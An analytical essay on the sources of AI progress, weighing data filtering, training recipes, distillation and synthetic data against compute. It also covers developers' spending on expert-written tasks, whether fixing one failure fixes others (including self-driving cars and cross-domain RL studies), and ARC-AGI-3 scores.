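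The team trained models at five levels of compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each level it tried several model sizes and used each model's loss on unseen text from its own dataset to find the best size. To compare the datasets themselves, the team used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy question sets, mostly multiple choice. Loss was unsuitable for this comparison because a model predicts text best when the text resembles its training data. The team then converted the OLMES scores into efficiency gains. Each point on the curves combined at least three runs with different random seeds.

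At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data brought a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold for recipes. Millidge would therefore have won the bet, at least for small models.

A rougher comparison supports the same conclusion. Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, cost $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than GPT-2's cost of about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this reduction could come from multiplying four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently, and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that fit the total, so they add little to the evidence from the experiment.

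### Why the two gains don't multiply

The team concluded that the gains from data and recipes were mostly independent. Independent efficiency gains should multiply, giving 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. But when the team measured the two changes together, the joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years (1.57⁶). Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap, because the one-standard-deviation range for the joint gain is 1.49 to 1.65 times a year, or 11 to 20 times over the whole period.

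The team based its conclusion on test scores. It trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset with about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted this equation to the results:

score = average + recipe effect + data effect

The equation explained 88% of the variation, so a better dataset added roughly the same number of points whichever recipe the team used. The other 12% includes both noise and real interactions between data and recipes, which the team can't separate because it trained each combination only once.

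Two improvements can each add their full points to a score even when their compute savings don't multiply. Suppose the 2019 recipe and data score 40 with a certain amount of compute, 37 with a quarter of it, 34 with a tenth and 31 with a twentieth, and that the newer recipe always adds 3 points and the newer data always adds 6. Changing only the recipe then gives a score of 40 with a quarter of the compute, because the old version scored 37 there. Changing only the data gives 40 with a tenth. Changing both adds 9 points, which gives 40 with a twentieth of the compute. That is a 20-fold saving, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 40-fold. The savings overlap because scores flatten as compute grows, so the last few points require the largest increases in compute. Something similar may explain the team's figures, though real interactions between the recipe and the data could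 also contribute.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they combined several changes to the Transformer.

As with compute and the Transformer, how much credit each change gets therefore depends on the order in which we count the gains. The table assumes the team measured each gain separately against the 2019 starting point.

| Change made first | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Data's share (in logarithms) |
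|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Recipe | 4.05× | 3.7× | 52% |

Data accounts for about 72% of the gain by the Shapley value, which averages the two. But a developer that already had the 2025 dataset would have gained very little from the 2025 recipe at this scale.

### What would change with larger models

The team thinks its results understate the value of model research because GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest runs in this experiment. Many inventions keep large models from failing, for example by preventing sudden spikes during training or by fitting a long text into memory, without making small models more efficient. The team saw a minor example when its version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on one dataset. A recipe that lets a developer use a thousand times more compute may be worth far more than 3.7 times, but small runs can't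 measure that.

The choice of test matters too. Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with patents, court opinions, program code and scientific papers, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The team says this is because such material doesn't help much with easy questions in everyday English. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a coding test.

Careful filtering may also matter less as models grow, because a larger model has more capacity to absorb bad text and still learn from the good text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of different sizes on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of that sample, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of it. The smallest model, with 15 million weights, did better with most of the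 filters. Models with 330 million weights or more did better on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes through the data. A model of that size even benefited when the researchers added documents with the words in random order, presumably because it could still learn which words tend to occur together.

Mohri and colleagues' title alludes to Sutton's essay, but filters may remain useful for a long time. The researchers estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl archive would beat using a standard filter only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. This estimate is a very long extrapolation from models with at most 7 billion weights.

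Selection still helps at more ordinary scales. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple trained over 500 models, using up to 10²² FLOP. They ranked web pages by how closely they resembled practice questions from benchmarks, then trained on the highest-ranked pages. Their method was 4.7 times as efficient as using unfiltered data and 2.1 times as efficient as using DCLM-Baseline, a strong public dataset. The best share of pages to keep rose with scale, from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to a projected 30% at 10²³. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend like this with a different type of filter, and suggests that the Apple team's extrapolation explains the disagreement. Even if larger models need looser filters, the Apple team's method stayed 1.8 to 2.8 times as efficient as strong baselines across a thousandfold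 range of compute.

Filtering is also limited because it selects from a fixed stock of text. Most of the datasets in the experiment on Patel's website are selections from the same Common Crawl. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that filters can bring the average quality of data closer to the best that people have written but can't go beyond it. To exceed that level, people or models have to produce new data.

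### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation is training one model to imitate another. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. For each missing word in a text, BERT gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and DistilBERT learned to reproduce those probabilities. They carry more information than the correct word alone because they also show which other words would fit nearly as well. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute.

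That 3% leaves out the compute that trained BERT. A study that counts only the student's compute will record a software gain of over thirtyfold, although the teacher's compute made much of that gain possible. So distillation is less of an alternative to compute than it looks. It is still very useful for making models that take little compute to run, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes it as the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has been falling about threefold a year.

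Patel's *The sample efficiency black hole* uses distillation, or training on another model's answers, to argue that data drives most progress. According to Epoch AI, open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Patel reasons that competitors can't extract a leading developer's training tricks through distillation, and that the tricks therefore can't matter very much. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, illicitly trained on its models' outputs. The short lag is only weak evidence for Patel's conclusion, because competitors can also learn methods from published research or discover them independently.

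Synthetic data is the broader term for training material that any model produces, not just a better one. In rephrasing, for instance, a model might turn a rambling forum thread about spreadsheets into a clear question and answer. Researchers at Meta trained over a thousand models to measure the effect of synthetic data (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025). With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and training only on artificial textbooks gave a notably higher loss on many subjects. Models with more than about 8 billion weights didn't necessarily write better training text than smaller ones. This suggests that rephrasing mostly makes existing information easier to learn, since a larger model should have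 had more knowledge to add.

Developers already do this on a large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data to train Trinity Large, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text. If all the rephrased text went into the model's training mix of 20 trillion tokens, it made up about a third, close to the share that worked best in Meta's experiments.

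Synthetic data can go beyond what people have written when a program can check the answers. A developer can have a model generate many mathematics problems and solutions, then train only on those that pass the check. Patel describes RL in general as a way of making synthetic data, but outside mathematics and code, someone usually has to build a grader first.

Epoch AI isn't sure that better data accounts for all of the rapid software progress. Some of the studies that found very fast progress tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data.

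### How much human work the data takes

When people say that data drives progress, they can mean anything from an automatic filter to a lawyer writing practice cases. These need very different amounts of human work.

| Kind of data | How developers make it | Work that people keep doing |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | A classifier scores pages and keeps the best | Occasionally improve the filter |
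| Model-generated text | A model rewrites pages or writes new material | Choose what to generate and check samples |
| Expert-written tasks | Specialists write instructions, answers and graders | Write and repair new tasks for each skill |

Ultra-FineWeb, the 2025 dataset in the experiment, belongs mainly in the first row. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to rely less on human judgement. They gathered candidate examples of good text, including real textbooks, educational material written by language models and web pages that a language model had rated highly. To test each kind, they continued training a nearly finished model with some of that text mixed in and checked whether its scores improved. The examples that helped became the "good" half of 600,000 samples used to train a small classifier. The classifier is simple enough to score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours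 on an ordinary machine with 80 processors.

The 2019 filter arguably depended more on people, since Reddit users had read and voted on the pages. The 12.0-fold gain therefore came with a shift away from human judgement of individual documents. People still designed the new filters, but that is closer to inventing a general method than to fixing particular failures.

Filtering can be part of human refinement if somebody aims it at a known weakness. DataComp-LM chose the examples for DCLM-Baseline's classifier by trying out candidates and comparing benchmark scores. Apple's researchers automated that step, so a person who noticed that a model was bad at chemistry could write some chemistry questions and let a program find millions of relevant pages. When the researchers selected data for the tests they would later use, the models did best on those tests but lost some broader ability. Models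 trained on data selected for 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the baselines on the original tests. A modest amount of human work on questions can evidently guide the selection of a very large amount of data.

Expert-written tasks are at the other extreme. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. Data companies have advertised for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic merger documents. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on this kind of work, but the experiment didn't include any of it.

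The experiment is evidence against the strongest form of the compute claim, at least for small models, because the choice of data made a very large difference with the same compute and recipe. Someone who believes in a fixed recipe can accept this, since the looser definition lets the data change and a filter that runs on one machine doesn't require a large team of specialists. Mohri and colleagues' results are also consistent with the filter becoming unnecessary given enough compute, though not soon.

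The result shows that data matters, but it gives much less support to the view that people drive progress by finding and fixing failures, because the gain came mostly from automatic selection during pretraining. Expert-written tasks are used mainly in post-training, which, as thezvi notes, produced nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. The experiment therefore left out the stage where experts could have contributed most.

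Millidge's example, Qwen3, doesn't fill this gap. The differences in pretraining data that Alibaba describes are largely text that earlier models wrote and labels that software assigned. Better data may therefore have improved Qwen3 a lot, with little of that improvement coming from people writing tasks one by one.

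## What developers spend on people and on computing

Developers pay people to write tasks one by one, but they spend far more on computing. The higher spending doesn't by itself make computing the more important input, because everything else can depend on a cheap input.

### What a task costs

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. The simulated software costs extra. A basic copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. If 300 tasks used the Slack copy, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

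Two founders said a developer pays four to five times as much to be the only buyer of a task. What one developer pays for a task can therefore be well below what its maker earns from it.

Prices in China seem broadly similar. The Chinese technology outlet 硅星人 reports in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) that a record of how somebody used an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440). A complete record of a piece of office work can sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500).

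### What training on a task costs

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, written for Mechanize, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated the computing cost of training models on a task. At the time, a model used about 100,000 tokens per attempt at a difficult task. They expected this to reach 500,000 within a year, because attempts had been getting about five times longer each year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. They assumed 64 attempts per training run, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1, and five runs over the life of the task.

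| | August 2025 | Expected a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost of one attempt at $15 per million tokens | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Cost of 64 attempts (one run) | $96 | $480 |
| Cost of five runs | $480 | $2,400 |

They argued that a developer that spends $2,400 on training with a task would be foolish to save money by buying a bad task for $100. They forecast that within about a year, leading developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models.

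That forecast looks somewhat too high. Barber and Denain's interviews, from around the start of 2026, put $2,000 at the top of the usual range, and the Chinese prices from November 2026 are no higher. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese records may not include graders and nobody publishes the average price that leading American developers pay. Some tasks probably cost thousands of dollars to make. At Mechanize one engineer spends about a week on each, and an engineer earning $200,000 a year costs nearly $4,000 a week. A seller could charge each developer less than that by selling the same task to several of them.

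The estimate of $2,400 also depends on what a token costs the developer, and it uses a selling price of $15 per million tokens. At that price, a task that costs $200 would be 8% of the combined cost of the task and its compute, and a task that costs $2,000 would be 45%. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If a similar ratio applied to Mechanize's example, the developer would spend about $360 on compute, and the task would be 36% to 85% of the combined cost.

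Mechanize used the selling price because chips can't earn money from customers while they are being used for training. This makes sense if customers are waiting, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand exceeded its available compute. The lower figure is better for comparison with company accounts, which record what developers paid.

### What developers spend in total

OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on training in 2026, up from just over $9 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025), which relays a report by The Information. Barber and Denain use the same $19 billion figure for OpenAI's research compute. The forecast is more than a year old. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 (Quartz, 2026), but that total includes the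 cost of serving customers.

OpenAI forecast that it would spend $500 million on buying training data in 2026 and expected this cost to fall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. On these figures, it would spend 38 times as much on research compute as on data.

The best-known figure for Anthropic comes from a September 2025 report by The Information, cited by Barber and Denain, that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Actual spending may have been much lower. The venture capital firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. That estimate covers only part of the market and wouldn't include environments that Anthropic builds itself.

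Anthropic's spending on computing is much better documented. Tom's Hardware calculates from the company's prospectus that it spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. At that annual rate, a full $1 billion for environments would be about 8% of the two costs combined.

A billion dollars would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each. Training on all of them would cost $2.4 billion in compute at Mechanize's prices, or about $360 million at the lower cost. Both figures are far below what either company spends on research compute, so most of that compute presumably goes to other things, such as pretraining, experiments and tasks that developers make themselves.

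Spending on people is growing quickly, as suppliers' revenue shows. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade tasks, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that develop AI models. Together, those companies paid Mercor less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spent on research and internal compute.

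Mercor pays its specialist contractors 60–70% of what it bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. By July 2026 it was billing at a rate of $2 billion a year, twice its rate four months earlier.

Mercor is only one of several suppliers. Kourabi and Patel report that Scale AI's revenue exceeded $1.4 billion in 2024, and 硅星人 cites a Forbes figure of about $1.2 billion for Surge AI in the same year. Developers therefore probably spend billions of dollars in total on outside specialists, although not all of these companies' revenue comes from training AI models.

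### Developers' own staff

Human labour also includes researchers and engineers, who are expensive. Visa filings reported in 2025 listed salaries of $200,000 to $530,000 for 29 technical employees at OpenAI and $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 at Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*. OpenAI was setting aside about $20 billion in extra stock pay through 2030.

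Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At a guessed average salary of $500,000, the company would pay them about $2.7 billion a year before stock. That is more than twice the environment budget it discussed, but less than a quarter of what it spends on research and internal compute. The total includes pay for people in sales and other jobs that have little to do with improving models.

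In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). The remaining 42% covered salaries, stock pay, purchased data, marketing and everything else, so it is an upper limit on what the company spent on people.

It is unclear how much of the payroll counts as human refinement. 硅星人's sources say that about nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek work on data. If that is typical, a comparison that counts only purchased tasks misses much of the human effort. But data work can also mean building automatic filters. The split of payroll between research and serving customers is also uncertain. Epoch AI had to assume that 40% of OpenAI's stock pay went towards running models, because 40% of its compute did.

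Computing is also becoming part of what it costs to employ someone. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of AI tokens a day, and some use over $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. At $600 a day, that is $150,000 over 250 working days. Mercor, which sells human expertise, spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, not counting contractors' pay, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

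### What spending shares can prove

Whether a large share of spending means a large share of importance depends on how well one input can replace another. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. In the Cobb–Douglas version, inputs substitute for each other smoothly:

ability = A × C^a × T^b

C is spending on compute, T is spending on tasks, and A is a constant. With prices fixed, 1% more compute raises ability by about a%, and 1% more tasks raises it by about b%. A developer that wants the most ability for its money will shift spending until an extra dollar brings the same gain on either input. That gain is a × ability / C for compute and b × ability / T for tasks. Setting them equal gives:

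C / T = a / b

If the formula is right, spending shares show how much each input matters at the margin. If a developer spends $19 billion on compute and $1 billion on tasks, and doubling both would double ability, then a is 0.95 and b is 0.05.

The opposite assumption is that compute and tasks are strict complements, like cars and drivers. Suppose every dollar of tasks requires exactly $19 of compute:

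ability = min(C / 19, T)

The same developer would again spend $19 billion and $1 billion, because any extra spending on only one side would be wasted. But changing the budget would have very different effects.

| Change | Effect with smooth substitution | Effect with strict complements |
|---|---|---|
| Double compute only | +93% | None |
| Double tasks only | +3.5% | None |
| Double both | +100% | +100% |
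| Halve compute only | −48% | −50% |
| Halve tasks only | −3.4% | −50% |

Losing half the tasks would save the developer only $500 million. The model would lose half its ability if the inputs were strict complements, but hardly any if they substituted smoothly for each other.

Now suppose that only $500 million worth of good tasks exists. If tasks and compute are strict complements, the developer would cut its compute spending to $9.5 billion, since it couldn't use any more. Tasks would still be 5% of its spending, even though the shortage of tasks would be its only constraint. The share would also be 5% if chips were scarce instead.

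Mechanize's argument that cheap tasks waste compute relies on compute being more useful when tasks are better. The argument can still hold if extra compute makes up for some flaws in a task. For example, extra attempts can partly make up for a task that is too hard, but not for a faulty grader.

Growth rates are consistent with both formulas. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 ran at about 3.4 times its 2025 rate, while Anthropic's research and internal compute grew nearly fivefold in a year. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a Scale AI manager who says that RL has grown from under a quarter of the company's training work to more than half in six months, and that RL needs much more compute than earlier methods. Strict complements would grow together like this, but so would smooth substitutes if developers' budgets grew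 and relative prices stayed the same.

OpenAI's forecast is more informative. The company expected to pay less for data while its computing bill rose. If data and computing were strict complements, that could happen only if data became much cheaper or OpenAI made more of it in-house, perhaps with models. But this is only a forecast, and Mercor's growth since then makes it look doubtful.

Both formulas also assume that a developer can adjust its purchases freely. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and some contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Its spending in 2026 therefore partly reflects what it expected in 2025. With tasks, a developer may be willing to buy more than suppliers can make.

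### Whether good tasks are scarce

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand from AI developers is three to four times what the company can supply, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Mercor also estimates that leading developers have only 2–5% of the data they need. Both claims help Mercor, which is looking for investors. It raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026 (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026).

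A shortage that severe should push up prices. Specialists do earn more. Mercor pays them $111 an hour on average and advertises up to $250 for doctors, while AI trainers in general average $31. But *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If specialists were the scarcest part of the process, they should have been able to demand a larger share of the revenue.

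Contractors also seem to have room to work more. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day. That is about $133 each a day, or little more than an hour's work at the average rate. This fits what founders told Barber and Denain, that experts are easier to find than to manage and check.

Developers could afford more tasks. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so another billion dollars' worth of tasks would have used less than 1% of it. Developers didn't buy more either because the extra tasks would have added too little or because suppliers couldn't have made enough good ones in time. Chinese developers' behaviour suggests that quality is a large part of the problem. 硅星人 reports that these developers have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy, test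 what individual datasets contribute, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

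## Whether fixing one failure fixes others

The benefit of another billion dollars' worth of tasks depends on how much each task fixes. Practice at deleting spreadsheet columns might teach a model only to delete columns. Or it might teach the model to check how each edit affects the rest of the sheet, which would prevent mistakes with rows and formulas too. Carry-over is this kind of improvement on tasks the model wasn't trained on, caused by training on others.

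If fixing one failure also fixes many other kinds, developers can repair a modest number, add compute and expect most of the rest to disappear. Otherwise, they need separate tasks and graders for every kind of failure and have to keep making repairs indefinitely.

In the 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel asked Sholto Douglas of Anthropic whether developers faced a decade of building a special environment for every skill. Douglas called this a question of efficiency, because developers can save experts' time by using compute for more attempts. That concerns the effort each fix takes, but the total effort also depends on how many fixes developers have to make.

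In people, one skill often predicts similar skills. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this isn't true of AI, and gives an example from researchers at Apple. In their math problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this to problems. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably solve the kiwi problem. It matters whether they improved because they reason better in general or because somebody trained them on problems with irrelevant details.

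### A model of rare failures

Suppose an AI system has a million kinds of failure, ranked from the commonest to the rarest, and their frequency falls as one over rank. The second kind is half as common as the first, and the thousandth is a thousandth as common. These numbers are purely illustrative. If engineers fix the commonest k kinds, the share of failures they remove is:

share removed = H(k) / H(1,000,000)

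Here H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, a sum that grows very slowly. H(1,000) is 7.49 and H(1,000,000) is 14.39, so fixing the thousand most common kinds removes 52% of failures. Fixing the ten thousand most common kinds removes only 16 percentage points more.

Now let each repair also fix nine other kinds. The benefit depends heavily on which nine.

| Repairs | No carry-over | Nine next commonest kinds | Nine kinds at random |
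|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 68% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 84% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 100% | 100% |

If the nine extra kinds of failure that each repair fixes are the next most common ones, a thousand repairs achieve as much as ten thousand would without carry-over. If the nine are random, carry-over adds almost nothing to the first thousand repairs, because most kinds of failure are so rare that removing a few thousand of them hardly matters.

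If repairs carried over much more widely, far fewer would be needed. Suppose each repair also makes every other kind of failure 0.1% less common, perhaps because the model learns to check its work. A thousand repairs would then remove 82% of failures, nearly as many as 100,000 isolated ones. If each repair takes 100 tasks and each task costs $1,000, the thousand repairs would cost $100 million and the 100,000 isolated ones would cost $10 billion.

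A larger model could have a similarly broad effect. If it halved the rate of every kind of failure, it would at first prevent as many failures as about 750 isolated repairs. After engineers had fixed the thousand most common kinds, matching the same halving would take about another 30,000 repairs, because only the rarer kinds would be left. More compute therefore becomes a better investment than individual repairs as the common failures disappear, provided that it also reduces the rare ones.

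Nobody knows whether real failures follow this curve. The model also counts all failures equally, although a rare one can do far more harm than a common one. Engineers who build self-driving cars have faced both problems for years.

### Self-driving cars

A self-driving car can learn ordinary driving from a few weeks on the road. The difficulty is the many rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a truck. Each is unlikely on any given trip, but a large fleet runs into them every day.

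Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system until 2022, described the work to Patel in October 2025 as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. He said "every single nine is a constant amount of work", and Tesla gained two or three in about five years. Karpathy took a faultless ride in one of Google's self-driving cars around 2014, but Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, didn't open a driverless service to the public until 2020, and then only around Phoenix.

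Each additional nine of reliability means cutting failures to a tenth. If each repair fixed only one kind of failure, the illustrative model would require about 237,000 repairs for the first such cut and another 629,000 for the second. Under Karpathy's rule, each nine takes the same amount of work, which would be much better. This suggests that fixing some failures helps with others, or that tools steadily improve. But the rule is one engineer's impression, based on only two or three nines.

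Progress since then has been fast. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 in February 2026, when it operated in six metropolitan areas. It reported that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries in 127 million miles without a human driver than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is the company's own analysis, but an earlier version published in a peer-reviewed journal found an 85% reduction over 56.7 million miles.

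Even so, an excellent average hasn't prevented specific failures. Waymo's cars were already very good at avoiding pedestrians and obeying traffic lights, but they didn't reliably stop for school buses. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of the cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Several happened after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. The company recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles that December.

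A different kind of failure occurred the same month, when a power cut in San Francisco showed that Waymo's method for handling one dark traffic light didn't work reliably when many went out at once. The cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm what they had detected. With so many lights out, the requests piled up, and cars blocked the streets while they waited for answers.

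It is hard to say how much of the later progress came from larger learned models. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo report good evidence that scale helps in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained models on 500,000 hours of driving and found that prediction improved as a power law in compute, much as it does for language. The larger models also drove better in simulations where their actions affected what happened next. Tesla also chose to rely more on learned models in 2024, when it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a neural network.

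But Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver years before it published these results, and getting there took a great deal of other engineering. Its cars use cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, and remote staff assist them. Tesla uses cameras and no lidar, and when it launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in each car to monitor it. The comparison suggests that a large network was not yet enough by itself, though the companies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Learned models better explain how quickly Waymo has entered new cities since 2024, because driving skill from one city evidently carried over to the next, though Waymo also had more money and more cars by then.

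A language model can be useful even if it is less reliable, since a user can often check its output, such as a spreadsheet, before relying on it. It needs to be more reliable when it works alone for a long time. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes only 37% of jobs without an error. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes 90% without an error.

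### Training on one subject and testing on others

Researchers can measure carry-over by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. Such tests can be misleading, because almost any training may teach a model general habits, such as putting its answer in the required place. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family repeatedly on a single mathematics problem. Its score on a test of 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, but rewarding the model only for the format of its answers would have produced all but 8.6 points of that gain. Douglas gave Patel much the same explanation of early gains in RL, saying that one example can teach a model to format its answers and to go back when an approach isn't working.

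*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the kind of practice matters as much as the subject. Models that other teams had trained with RL to write correct programs improved at mathematics by only 0.65 points on average. The researchers instead trained their own models on puzzles about code, such as predicting a program's output or working out which input had produced a given result. Two versions with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics without practising on any mathematics problems. Tracing a program step by step probably has more in common with following a mathematical argument than writing a program that passes tests does. The version that gained more also started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve.

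The clearest evidence that fixing one failure may not fix others comes from *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), by Cheng, Hao and colleagues. They collected 92,000 tasks in six subjects, trained Qwen models on one subject at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects. They improved much at logic puzzles, simulation tasks and questions about tables only when the training included tasks of the same type.

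The researchers attribute this to pretraining text, which contains a lot of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three. Practice in one subject can bring out abilities the model already has in another, but abilities it mostly lacks need tasks of their own. Someone who credits compute can therefore expect broader pretraining to help gains carry over to more subjects, because it gives RL more abilities to bring out. But those who credit people can point out that much office work resembles the tables more than the mathematics, since companies rarely publish their internal spreadsheets or explain how they made them.

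Carry-over may also shrink as models improve. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights to play Kuhn poker, a simplified game with a three-card deck, against copies of itself. Its mathematics results improved by 8.6%, though it had trained only on poker. When the team applied the method to a stronger model that had already learned to reason at length, the average improvement was only 2.0%. We would expect this if a model's first RL training teaches general habits that later training can't teach it again.

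These were all fairly small open models, and most had practised on only one subject. None of the experiments tested Amodei's idea that training on many varied environments produces general ability.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests the largest models on tasks they haven't seen, though it doesn't control what went into their training. The benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into a series of turn-based games without instructions. The model has to discover by experiment what its actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve every game. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

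At first, this looked like strong evidence that improvements carry over only to similar tasks. The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, uses visual puzzles that don't change while the model works on them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from July 2026, at 92.5% on those puzzles and only 7.8% on the games. A model could evidently become very good at inferring rules from a static picture and still do very poorly when it had to explore.

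Then scores rose extremely quickly, partly because of how testers ran the models. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The setup adapted to OpenAI's models also keeps their reasoning between moves and condenses older material, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July figure in the right-hand column is OpenAI's own and comes from a run with two similar settings, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

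| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

News reports often compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which mixes the two setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard setup with maximum effort, so memory clearly matters a lot. But scores also rose by more than 50 points within each setup between July and September, which a change of setup can't explain. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

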